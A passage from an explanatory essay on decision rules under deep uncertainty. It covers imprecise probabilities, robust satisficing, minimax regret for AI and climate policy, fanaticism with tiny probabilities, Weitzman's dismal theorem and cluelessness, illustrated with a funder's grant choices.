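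The permissive rule avoids these problems by recommending very little. It allows all three options in the original table, including ones that do badly under most probabilities in the range. A looser version, called Maximal, rejects an option only if some single alternative is better under every probability. It would even allow a split worth 4.4 and 1.9 points, which is not the best choice at any value of *p*. A stricter version allows only options that are best under every probability, and no option here meets that condition.

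### Should a rational person have a single probability?

Imprecise probabilities can also lead to bad sequences of choices. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses two bets to argue that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. Someone can accept or refuse each bet:

- Bet A loses $10 if a hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the hypothesis is true and loses $10 if it is false.

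Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. Suppose her probability for the hypothesis runs from 0.1 to 0.7. At 0.7, bet A has an expected value of 15 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.7 = −$2.50, so the permissive rule lets her refuse it. At 0.1, bet B has an expected value of 15 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.9 = −$7.50, so she may refuse that one too. The rule therefore lets her pass up a certain $5, even if she knew from the start that she would be offered both bets. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because bet A is worth taking at any probability below 0.6 and bet B at any probability above 0.4.

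One might reply that she should accept bet B once she has refused bet A. Elga thinks this would be strange for someone who values every dollar equally, since a bet she has already refused doesn't change what bet B is worth. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) answer that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

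A foundation could make the same mistake with grants. It might refuse an AI grant this year because AGI may not be the main danger, then refuse a biosecurity grant next year because AGI may be the main danger, even though making both grants would have helped in either case. As with the bargaining method, planning grants together would help but can't cover every decision, so the objection has some weight in practice even if Bradley and Steele are right about what rationality requires.

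Another argument for precise probabilities comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Suppose the funder thinks that 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 are equally likely to be the correct probability that AGI is the main danger. Her overall probability is then

(0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4

If the funder can say how likely each figure in the range is to be correct, then she has a single probability and should split the money. A defender of imprecise probabilities therefore has to deny that she can say this.

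The philosopher John Broome gives more practical advice on climate change. He accepts that the evidence doesn't determine a unique probability for every outcome, but tells policymakers to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the main worry about this advice is that the best option under someone's best guess could be disastrous under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. If the funder's best guess for *p* is 0.46, for example, AGI safety has an expected gain of 3.68 points and the split 3.65, so she would give up the hedge for an extra 0.03 points. If she should have used 0.1, AGI safety would have an expected gain of only 0.8 points and the split 2.75.

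Broome could answer that her estimate might just as easily be too low, and that AGI safety would gain far more than the split if the right figure were 0.7. That is a good answer if she has a reason to centre her estimate on 0.46. If 0.46 is little better than a guess, her decision depends on a second decimal place she can't defend, since a guess of 0.45 would favour the split.

### Good enough under most probabilities

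Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, define robust satisficing as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. The funder therefore doesn't have to find the best option. The approach is popular among engineers and policy analysts who work on deep uncertainty, but Mogensen and Thorstad found that philosophers had written very little about it.

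They compare robust satisficing with an older rule called the domain criterion, which recommends the option that is best under the largest share of the probabilities. In the original table, the domain criterion favours AGI safety, which is best in about 41% of the range from 0.1 to 0.7, compared with 30% for the split and 29% for pandemics. Robust satisficing favours the split if the funder regards an expected gain of 2.5 points as good enough, because the split meets this standard in the whole range, while AGI safety meets it in 65% and pandemics in 67%.

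Mogensen and Thorstad treat each probability as a voter. Under the domain criterion, each one votes for its favourite option, as in most democratic elections. Under robust satisficing, each votes for every option it finds acceptable, as in approval voting. One advantage of approval voting is that similar candidates don't take votes from each other. Suppose there are two nearly identical AGI projects, one slightly better when *p* is below 0.6 and the other when it is above. Under the domain criterion, they would get about 24% and 17% of the vote, and the split would win with 30%. Under robust satisficing, the same voters would approve of both projects, and having two of them would not change the split's score.

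This advantage depends on using a fixed standard. Analysts usually call an option good enough if its regret is small, but that standard can change when somebody proposes a new option, as it did with the crash programme. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, especially for global catastrophes. They point out that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, in which case no one's choices would have involved any regret.

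The funder still has to decide where to set the threshold. If she requires an expected gain of 4 points, AGI safety meets it in 33% of the range, the split in 17% and pandemics in none of it. With any threshold between about 3.6 and 5.6 points, she would put everything into AGI safety, so a robust choice in this sense is not always cautious.

Another difficulty is that measuring shares of the range looks like treating every part of it as equally likely. If the funder does that, Savage's argument gives her a single probability of 0.4, and she doesn't need a special rule. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the range may instead represent an imprecise attitude, in which case no figure in it is correct and the shares are not probabilities. But they add that analysts often describe probabilities under deep uncertainty as "unknown", which implies that a correct figure exists. They draw no firm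 conclusion, and leave open whether another voting method would be better than approval voting.

### Testing policies in many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making around 2000. Analysts use computers to simulate how several policies would perform in many possible futures, then look for the conditions that make each policy fail.

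Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application to climate policy. Robalino and Lempert wanted to know when governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax:

1. They built a model of many people and companies that make different choices about energy.
2. They compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two.
3. They used data and theory to find a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, such as how much energy costs affect economic growth.
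4. A search algorithm selected 1,611 combinations of these quantities to represent the much larger number of possible futures.
5. They varied the five quantities that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret in every future.
6. They searched the full set of possibilities for cases that would overturn their conclusions.

The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people had different preferences and either learned about new technologies by adopting them or could make them much cheaper by using them widely. Robalino and Lempert also mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of these economic effects. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. A government could use this result without agreeing on exact probabilities.

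Simulations can also reveal better options. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* discusses a similar analysis of flood walls, in which early results might suggest a layout nobody had considered. The funder in the table might likewise find a fourth project, such as preventing AI models from helping to design pathogens, that does well whichever danger is greater. This may be more useful than choosing the right rule for the original three. However, the results depend on the model, and nobody has a tested model of how misaligned AGI would cause a catastrophe. Mogensen and Thorstad also note that the method has no track record over the very long run.

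Lempert co-wrote RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which examined the main threats to civilisation: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The researchers estimated each threat's likelihood and potential harm only where they thought this was feasible, and considered whether the threat would change in the next decade. They found that overall risk had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising, although the risks from supervolcanoes and from asteroids and comets should stay constant. *Global Existential Risks*, an AEI commentary, notes that the assessment does not identify climate change as an existential risk.

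Such an assessment helps the funder decide which states to include in her table, but not what values to enter, because a quickly growing threat may still be very expensive to reduce. The choice of states can also change which option a rule favours. Suppose she adds a state in which nuclear war is the main danger. Pandemic funding gains 1.5 points there, because some of it pays for shelters that would also help survivors of a nuclear war, while the split gains 0.8 and AGI safety gains nothing. Maximin over outcomes now favours pandemics, whose worst gain is still 1, while minimax regret still favours the split.

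*The precautionary principle, uncertainty and the Noah's Ark problem* (Perry, 2013) applies minimax regret to choosing which species to save. Perry argues that climate change makes survival probabilities, the future value of species and the links between them too uncertain for Weitzman's kind of calculation. He recommends protecting the resilience of ecosystems, or the variety of roles species play in them, instead of maximising economic value.

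Suppose following Weitzman's ranking would preserve 100 units of value in a stable climate but only 20 in a badly disrupted one. A plan that protects whole ecosystems would preserve 80 in the stable climate and 60 in the disrupted one. The ranking's largest regret is 60 − 20 = 40, while the ecosystem plan's is 100 − 80 = 20, so Noah should protect the ecosystems.

This is a reasonable response to uncertainty about the climate. Perry also says that the various aims of conservation have no common measure, and minimax regret doesn't solve that problem. The regrets of 40 and 20 make sense only if Noah can measure what each plan preserves in the same units.

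### Cautious rules for AI policy

Policies on AI also depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as how hard alignment will be. SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compare three strategies across different levels of alignment difficulty and different timelines for AI that could transform society:

| Strategy | Conditions that favour it | Assessment |
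|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative development** | Alignment is easier and there is more time. | The most flexible strategy, and the least risky in itself |
| **Strategic advantage for one side** | Time is shorter or alignment is moderately difficult, especially if countries are unlikely to cooperate. | The riskiest in itself |
| **Global moratorium** | Alignment is very hard or time is extremely short. | The least viable |

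The comparison shows which strategy fits each situation, but a government that doesn't know its situation also needs to know how bad each mistake would be. Suppose cooperative development is worth 100 if alignment is easy and 0 if it is hard, while a moratorium is worth 90 if alignment is easy and 60 if it is hard. The largest regret, or the most value the government could lose by choosing the wrong strategy, is 60 for cooperative development and 10 for the moratorium, so minimax regret favours the moratorium. The moratorium also has the higher expected value if the chance that alignment is hard exceeds 1 in 7. But if a moratorium could permanently prevent the development of safe AI, it might be worth only 30 when alignment is easy. Its largest regret would then be 70, and minimax regret would favour cooperative development. The main question for a cautious government is therefore whether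 it could lift the moratorium later.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019) uses a similar asymmetry to guide the choice of research. Worley argues that wrongly trusting an alignment method could cause an existential catastrophe, while wrongly rejecting a good one would only delay safe AGI. Worley therefore concludes that researchers should choose assumptions that make false confidence less likely, even if they miss some methods that would have worked. This is sensible if AGI developers will wait for a reliable method, but if they won't, rejecting a good method could also lead to catastrophe.

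*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed recent application. It studies two promises that a regulator might make about frontier AI: to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI, and to limit how far development falls behind its full-speed schedule, so that a rival can't catch up. Whether the regulator can keep both depends on how much risk a given amount of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan therefore requires the promises to hold at every level of research productivity that the regulator can't rule out.

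Without safety research, the final model in Gan's main scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17.2 months with all of a laboratory's computing power. Development can take at most 30 months (18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay), so safety research must be at least 17.2 / 30 ≈ 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If it might be only half as productive, the work could take more than 34 months, and no policy could guarantee both that the danger stays under the ceiling and that the delay stays within 12 months.

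Gan proposes that the laboratory first put all its computing power into safety research and then follow its original development schedule. Computing power doubles every six months in this scenario, so after a year's delay the laboratory can follow the same schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research. The minimum productivity this plan needs is at most 21% higher than the least that any plan could need. At that minimum, one version of the plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

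The figures are based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurements. Even so, Gan's result shows why planning for the worst case still requires evidence about probabilities. The regulator has to decide which levels of productivity to rule out, and if it can't rule out very low ones, it can't offer a guarantee.

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result when a regulator doesn't know what a developer will learn about a new technology. They recommend an upfront fee, no further tax on research, and a strict limit on how far development can go. They worry that a long period without accidents may make the developer confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop, because the developer doesn't bear all the harm if something goes wrong. A tax that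 rises steadily with the amount of research can fail badly in this situation, but a strict limit cannot. If the regulator is learning too, it should move the limit as its own view of the technology's safety changes. According to Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo reached a related result in 2026, showing that a speed limit that adapts to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee.

Caution about AI doesn't always mean slowing it down. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that a policymaker who uses maximin over probabilities will always prefer more precautionary measures, such as higher taxes and stricter caps on low-quality content. This may be right for spam and misinformation, where the worst case is that AI does more harm than expected. But if the worst case is a pandemic that faster AI progress would have helped stop, the same rule could favour faster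 progress.

Other analyses use a single number. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when rival countries would rather pause than race to build superintelligence, and treats 15% as an evidence-based estimate of the chance of catastrophe. In its model, a country should pause if the risk is above a threshold that depends on how far ahead or behind the country is. As with the landowner's habitat, the exact figure matters only if reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and then a single number hides the disagreement about whether to pause.

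### Outcomes need values first

None of these rules determines what makes an outcome good. Dominitz and Manski treat that as a choice people make before applying any rule. The funder's table measures survival, but suppose she thinks that AI successors would carry on everything she values. AGI safety then gains nothing for her in either state. If the pandemic project still gains 1 and 4 points, and the split gains 0.5 and 2.5, the pandemic project is best in both states. Every rule would now select it, even though neither danger has become more or less likely.

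The rules also require different kinds of information about value. To use maximin over outcomes, the funder only has to rank the outcomes. To use robust satisficing over outcomes, the funder only has to separate acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones. Expected value and minimax regret require the funder to say how much better one outcome is than another. A pluralist who agrees with Berlin that liberty and happiness have no common measure may therefore be able to use maximin and robust satisficing but not expected value or minimax regret.

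RAND's analysts suggest checking whether a policy does reasonably well under several different sets of values. In the earlier example of mass surveillance, the programme raises the total from 0.72 to 0.727 if liberty has a weight of 10%, and lowers it to 0.69 if liberty has a weight of 50%. If a government can't decide between weights in this range, its largest regret is 0.03 if it adopts the programme and about 0.007 if it refuses, so under minimax regret it should refuse. But this result depends on the range of weights chosen and on how liberty and happiness are put on the same scale. If the government had considered only weights between 5% and 15%, it would have adopted the programme.

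## Do vast stakes and unforeseeable effects undermine the comparison?

A funder who has settled on her values and uses expected value can still get an answer she finds absurd. If the future is large enough, a minute chance of saving it outweighs any good she could be certain of doing. Preferring a tiny chance of a vast enough good to a certain large one is called fanaticism. She may also suspect that she can't tell whether her grants make the distant future better or worse. Philosophers call this cluelessness, and it arises even when the stakes are modest.

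### How a minute reduction in risk wins

Bostrom's later estimates of the future population are much larger than his figure of 10^23 for the Virgo Supercluster. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite his estimate that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10^32 century-long human lives, or 10^52 similar lives as computer simulations. He used 10^16 for a future confined to the Earth. The table shows how many lives two small reductions in extinction risk would save in expectation.

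| Future lives at stake | Risk falls by a millionth of a percentage point | Risk falls by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| **10^16** | 100 million | 0.0001 |
| **10^32** | 10^24 | 1 trillion |
| **10^52** | 10^44 | 10^32 |

Even if the largest figure has only a 1% chance of being right, the smaller reduction is worth 10^30 lives. Bostrom described it as worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^20 and much too low on his own figures. Both numbers far exceed the eight billion people alive today, so a funder who accepted the calculation would let all of them die to obtain a reduction in risk that nobody could detect.

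We might avoid this by rejecting the view that value adds up across lives. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks outcomes by average wellbeing. Suppose there are 10^10 people, each with a wellbeing of 1. Doubling everyone's wellbeing raises the average to 2, while adding a trillion people at 1.5 raises it to just under 1.5, so doubling is better on this view.

But Tarsney and Thomas point out that other beings count towards the average too, including past people, animals and any distant aliens. Suppose there are also 10^13 animals with an average wellbeing of 0. Doubling the wellbeing of the 10^10 people now gives an overall average of about 0.002, while adding the trillion new people gives 0.14. If there are enough of these other beings, average utilitarianism ranks options much as a view that adds up wellbeing does.

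Much of the case for reducing existential risk doesn't depend on such extreme numbers. Shulman's calculation used a reduction of 0.01 percentage points and counted only people alive today. The size of the future also doesn't affect how two projects rank if each lowers the chance of extinction, because it multiplies the benefits of both. But it can decide the ranking if one project protects life on Earth and the other slightly raises the chance of a future with 10^52 simulated lives.

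### A chain of gambles

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

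A funder could face a similar series. Suppose she can save a million lives for certain, and each further step doubles the number of lives but reduces the probability of success by a tenth:

| Steps taken | Lives saved if the project succeeds | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 million | 100% |
| **1** | 2 million | 90% |
| **2** | 4 million | 81% |
| **10** | 1 billion | 35% |
| **50** | 10^21 | 0.5% |
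| **153** | 10^52 | 1 in 10 million |

Each step raises the expected number of lives saved by 80%. If she takes them all, she gives up the certainty of saving a million lives for a gamble that almost always saves nobody.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** for any certain good and any probability, however tiny, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
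- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Intransitivity:** the theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

A funder who refuses to double the prize at some step isn't necessarily timid, because she might accept if the number of lives rose a thousandfold. She is timid if no increase would persuade her. If she accepts every step but still prefers the certain million to the final gamble, her preferences are intransitive and form a circle. She might then pay a little for each trade, including the last one back to the certain million, and end up with the same project and less money.

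Recklessness is essentially fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends it mainly by showing what people must accept to avoid it. They must reject trade-offs that look attractive at every step, and either rank some gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability determine the ranking. Their choices can depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. They may also have to rank gambles one way while already knowing that they would rank them differently if they learned more.

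Harris's *Summary* gives the example of a £1,500 donation, which could buy mosquito nets that will very probably save a life, or support an attempt to simulate brains in computers so that valuable lives could continue far into the future. The simulation project is probably physically impossible, but may have a much higher expected value. Wilkinson's argument shows that someone who refuses on principle to choose the simulation project has to give up something else she probably believes, though it does not make choosing the project comfortable.

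### The price of saying no

The most direct way to avoid recklessness is to limit how much value an outcome can have. If no outcome is more than a thousand times as good as saving a million lives, a one-in-a-million chance of even the best outcome is worth at most a thousandth as much as saving those lives for certain. The difficulties that MacAskill and Assadi raise for such a limit apply here too.

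Beckstead and Thomas raise another problem with a raffle. Suppose a funder has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and thinks no larger number could make up for lowering that chance to 9.9%. She can change the project so that success would save 10,000 lives in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 in the other. This seems a clear improvement. Another change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, which seems better again. After a thousand such changes, she has a 9.9% chance of saving an enormous number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final project is better than the original, which contradicts her view that no larger number could make up for the lower chance.

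Risk aversion offers only limited protection against recklessness. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a person can give bad outcomes extra weight by replacing the probability *p* of a prize with a smaller number r(*p*). If r(*p*) = *p*², a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion. But the gamble still ranks above a certain alternative if the prize is more than a trillion times as good, so the theory avoids recklessness only if value also has an upper limit.

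Other philosophers would ignore tiny probabilities. Bradley Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. It is hard to decide where to draw the line, but Beckstead and Thomas think the common version has a worse problem. A 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of countless slightly different ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability. Someone who ignored them all would see no value in that chance. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes instead, except to break ties, though they find the resulting theory too timid.

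Discounting small probabilities also works badly for a field made up of many small projects. Suppose a foundation ignores probabilities below one in a million, and each of its 1,000 grants lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million. Under this rule each grant is worthless when judged alone, even though together they lower the risk by one in 10,000, which is above the threshold. The foundation could apply the threshold to its whole programme, but then the value of a grant depends on how many others the foundation counts with it.

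Christian Tarsney has proposed a more moderate rule based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Taken alone, a 10% chance of saving 20 lives does not dominate saving one life for certain, because it usually saves nobody. But the funder is also uncertain how good the rest of the world will be. Suppose this uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with fairly thick tails, with a typical error of 100 lives. Once she adds this uncertainty to both options, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every total, so she should take it.

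In this example, a gamble with less than about a 1% chance of success can never dominate the certain life, whatever the prize. She may therefore refuse the devil's later offers. The drawback is that she may also accept them, since the rule rejects only dominated options. The threshold also depends on how uncertain she is about remote matters. If the typical error were a billion lives, the threshold would fall to about one in a billion.

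Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that people cannot consistently reject every fanatical trade. Doing so conflicts with the principles that preferences should not be circular, that an option is better than another if it dominates it in a minimal sense, and that any outcome can be made better or worse. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some of these gambles unranked. This is more defensible than rejecting them all, but it would give a foundation no answer in the cases where it was most tempted to gamble.

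In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues instead that decision theory breaks when values are huge, and that people can then put it aside without being irrational. This is reasonable advice about the devil's last offer. It is less helpful to a funder who used decision theory to conclude that the future mattered so much, because she would need to explain why it worked for that conclusion but fails for the next.

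### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Infinite stakes can also appear in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Martin Weitzman, whose method ranks the species for Noah's ark, showed in 2009 how this could happen with climate change. He considered how much society should give up today for one extra unit of consumption in the future. If consumption today is 1, the answer is

β × E[C^(−η)]

- C is future consumption.
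- η is the degree of risk aversion, as in Martin and Pindyck's model.
- β is the weight society gives to future welfare.
- E is the average over everything that might happen to consumption.

An extra unit of consumption is worth more when people are poorer, and its value rises without limit as consumption (C) approaches zero. Weitzman also assumes that the distribution of outcomes has a "fat tail", in which the probabilities of worse and worse poverty fall quite slowly. He assumes this because scientists have only limited data for estimating how widely outcomes could vary, so they can't be sure that extreme warming is very rare. If the probabilities fall more slowly than the harm grows, the average harm is infinite.

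Suppose, as a simpler case, that there is a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that welfare is −1 divided by consumption, with normal consumption set at 1. Half of catastrophes leave a tenth of normal consumption, a quarter leave a hundredth, an eighth leave a thousandth, and so on. Each step makes the outcome ten times worse but only half as likely. The contributions to expected welfare are therefore −0.05, −0.25, −1.25, −6.25 and so on, and their sum falls without limit. If each step were instead a twentieth as likely as the last, the contributions would shrink and the sum would be finite.

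The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if society regards the approach to zero consumption as infinitely bad and the tail is fat enough. A society that thought this way would give up nearly everything to avoid the slightest chance of ruin from any source, and people don't in fact do this. Governments may also be able to respond as they learn more about the climate, which would make the worst outcomes less likely.

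Limiting the harm makes the result finite, as Weitzman recognised, but the result then depends heavily on the limit. In the simple case, with the chance of catastrophe fixed at 1%, catastrophes contribute −2.8 to expected welfare if welfare can never fall below −1,000, and about −352 if the limit is −1 million.

The theorem gives modellers good reason to include extreme outcomes, but it is a poor guide to priorities. If pandemics, AI and climate change all have fat tails and unlimited harm, the expected loss from each is infinite, so a funder cannot rank them by comparing expected losses.

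### Does risk aversion favour preventing extinction?

Risk aversion may give someone an extra reason to prevent human extinction, depending on what she wants to avoid. In 2023, Rethink Priorities distinguished aversion to the worst states of the world, to one's own spending making no difference, and to unknown probabilities. It estimated that, under almost every kind and degree of risk aversion it considered, campaigns to free hens from cages averted more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as a leading malaria charity.

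Wanting to make a difference usually counts against existential risk work. Suppose one grant saves 100 lives for certain, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people. The second saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If a donor applies r(*p*) = *p*² to the difference her grant makes, the second grant's risk-weighted value is only 0.008 lives. But if success would also save 10^16 future lives, that value rises to 10,000, which again exceeds the first grant's 100.

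Richard Pettigrew argues that altruists who are averse to bad states of the world may not favour preventing extinction either, because survival could lead to a future full of suffering, which would be worse than extinction. The following example uses invented figures and again takes r(*p*) = *p*². A project lowers the chance of extinction by five percentage points, and the futures it saves are good or miserable in the same proportion as before.

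| | Good future (+100) | Extinction (0) | Miserable future (−100) | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the project** | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10 | −27 |
| **With the project** | 33% | 45% | 22% | 11 | −28.3 |

To get the risk-weighted value, we start from the worst outcome and add each improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Without the project, this is −100 + 0.8² × 100 + 0.3² × 100 = −27. The project raises the expected value but lowers this risk-averse value. Certain extinction would score 0, which is higher than the risk-weighted value with or without the project.

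Many people will take this as a reason to reject that form of risk aversion. The result also depends on a substantial chance of a miserable future. If that chance were 1%, with extinction at 50% and a good future at 49%, the project would raise the risk-weighted value from 22 to about 27. A risk-averse funder therefore can't decide whether to prevent extinction until she has judged how likely a miserable future is, which published forecasts of extinction don't cover.

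### Effects nobody can foresee

The philosopher James Lenman describes a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Centuries later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and ordinary acts also have effects that no one can foresee. A driver who stops to let someone cross the road may slightly change when several couples conceive their children, and so who is born in all later generations. Lenman argues that if the rightness of an act depends on its total consequences, people have almost no idea which acts are right.

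Hilary Greaves thinks cases of simple cluelessness, like the bandit's, are less troubling than they look. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but so might killing her, and the bandit has no evidence that favours either possibility. So he can treat these effects as cancelling out and act on the ones he can foresee.

In complex cluelessness, a person has some reasons to think that an act's unforeseeable effects tend to be better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Preventing malaria saves children, for example, but it may also affect population growth, the economy and the climate for generations. An AGI safety grant might prevent a catastrophe, or it might produce a technique that lets companies build dangerous systems sooner. A funder can't assume that these effects cancel out, because the reasons on each side are different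 and nothing suggests they are equally strong.

In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen combines this problem with imprecise probabilities and Maximal, the looser version of the permissive rule. Suppose a malaria grant saves 1,000 lives in the near term. An AGI safety grant of equal size might lower the chance of extinction by 0.002 percentage points or raise it by 0.001. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the AGI grant's expected effect ranges from 160,000 lives saved to 80,000 lost. It is better than the malaria grant under some reasonable probabilities and worse under others, so the rule allows either grant. Adding ten lives to the malaria grant doesn't change this, just as a small pay rise didn't settle the earlier choice between law and the clarinet.

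The malaria grant's own long-run effects could widen the range further. Mogensen concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory that takes the long-run future and the depth of our uncertainty seriously while supporting the usual priorities of effective altruism. A funder with a single best guess, as Elga and Broome recommend, can still rank the two grants. Mogensen's argument is strongest against someone who already accepts that her evidence supports only a range.

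### Consequences nobody has thought of

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the problem is more basic than missing probabilities, because people can describe some outcomes only in very broad terms and have never thought of others. "Humans settle space", for example, covers both wonderful and terrible futures. DiGiovanni therefore replaces ordinary expected value with a version that tries to include what we are unaware of, and argues that nobody can use it to rank any two strategies.

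His summary of the argument, *Cluelessness*, has three premises, roughly as follows:

1. To prefer an action because of its total consequences for everyone, a person needs reason to expect that an ideal reasoner with her evidence would give it a higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no such reason on balance.
3. Her understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions.

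It follows that nobody can justify preferring any action to any other on these grounds.

DiGiovanni argues that, without arbitrary guesses, we can't weigh the possible effects even of preventing a misaligned AGI from disempowering humanity, though he does not claim that preventing this is harmful. Humans who stayed in control might settle space with cruel values, while an AI system might reflect more carefully before making its own values permanent. Research on controlling AI could also make companies complacent, or contribute to a race that ends in war.

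The natural reply is that a project's unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad. DiGiovanni answers that if someone thought of an important new danger in the project, the remaining unknowns would probably not shift by exactly enough to restore that balance. Another reply is that everyday choices also have unknown consequences, yet people can sensibly choose a gift for a friend. DiGiovanni agrees that they can, because they understand friends and gifts well enough and regularly get evidence of success. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. This makes the third premise hard to establish for every pair of actions, but it does not show that we understand the far future well enough to make a best guess about it.

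Readers critiqued the argument during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026, a competition that drew 76 essays, according to *Results*, the announcement of the winners. The judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, awarded ordinary prizes but withheld one of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. All three had already published work supporting the view under attack, so their verdict is limited evidence of the replies' quality.

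The winning essay gives an example in which someone is so uncertain about a claim that its probability could be below 1% or above 99%. One bet saves 100 lives if the claim is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and a safe option saves one life either way. Neither bet is better than the safe option under every probability. But tossing a coin to choose between the bets saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability, so a person who can't compare the individual options still has a reason not to choose the safe one.

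If half the money does half as much good, she could also split it between the bets and save 50 lives for certain. Spreading effort can therefore beat a safe but weak project even without usable probabilities. This depends on the bets doing no harm when they fail. If each would kill 100 people when its claim turned out wrong, splitting the money would save nobody on balance, and the safe option would be better. Complex cluelessness mostly concerns projects that might do harm.

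The essay also tries to apply the idea to real donations, suggesting that giving exactly $5 to a charity can't be the best choice because nothing would favour it over both $4.99 and $5.01. A reader pointed out that the three amounts might be equally good, and the author conceded that the test doesn't rule out the $5 donation. One judge worried more broadly that being best under one reasonable probability is weak support for a choice. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company, for example, might be best under one probability and terrible under another.

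Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that preferences can be justified to different degrees. One of his measures divides the gap between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The AGI grant ranges from −80,000 to 160,000, so its midpoint is 40,000 and its half-width is 120,000. Compared with the malaria grant, which saves 1,000 lives for certain, it scores (40,000 − 1,000) / 120,000 ≈ 0.33, a moderate preference for AGI safety. If the top of the range were 80,000, the score would be about −0.01, slightly favouring the malaria grant. One judge objected that the ends of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy, and here the ranking depends on them.

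Under a third approach, bracketing, people act only on the consequences they are not clueless about. This would lead many funders to favour near-term causes such as malaria nets. A prize-winning essay defends a version based on individual people, but the judges noted a difficulty with it. Malaria nets are probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so it is unclear which consequences the funder may set aside.

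In the discussion under DiGiovanni's summary, one reader said the argument should not change anyone's behaviour. If it is wrong, the funder should carry on as before, and if it is right, no other choice has better expected consequences. This reasoning works only if expected consequences are her only reasons for acting. A funder who no longer has reason to pay for an expensive project on the far future may still have good reason to keep a promise or help someone nearby.

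### One value, several values and open options

Any single value that can grow without limit, whether wellbeing or the number of possible futures, is vulnerable to fanaticism. Maxipok is a partial exception because it counts every OK outcome equally, regardless of population size. A project that lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore always ranks above one that lowers it by a billionth, however many people the second might bring into existence. But because maxipok gives no weight to anything else, it also ranks lowering that risk by a billionth above saving a billion people, unless their deaths would raise the risk.

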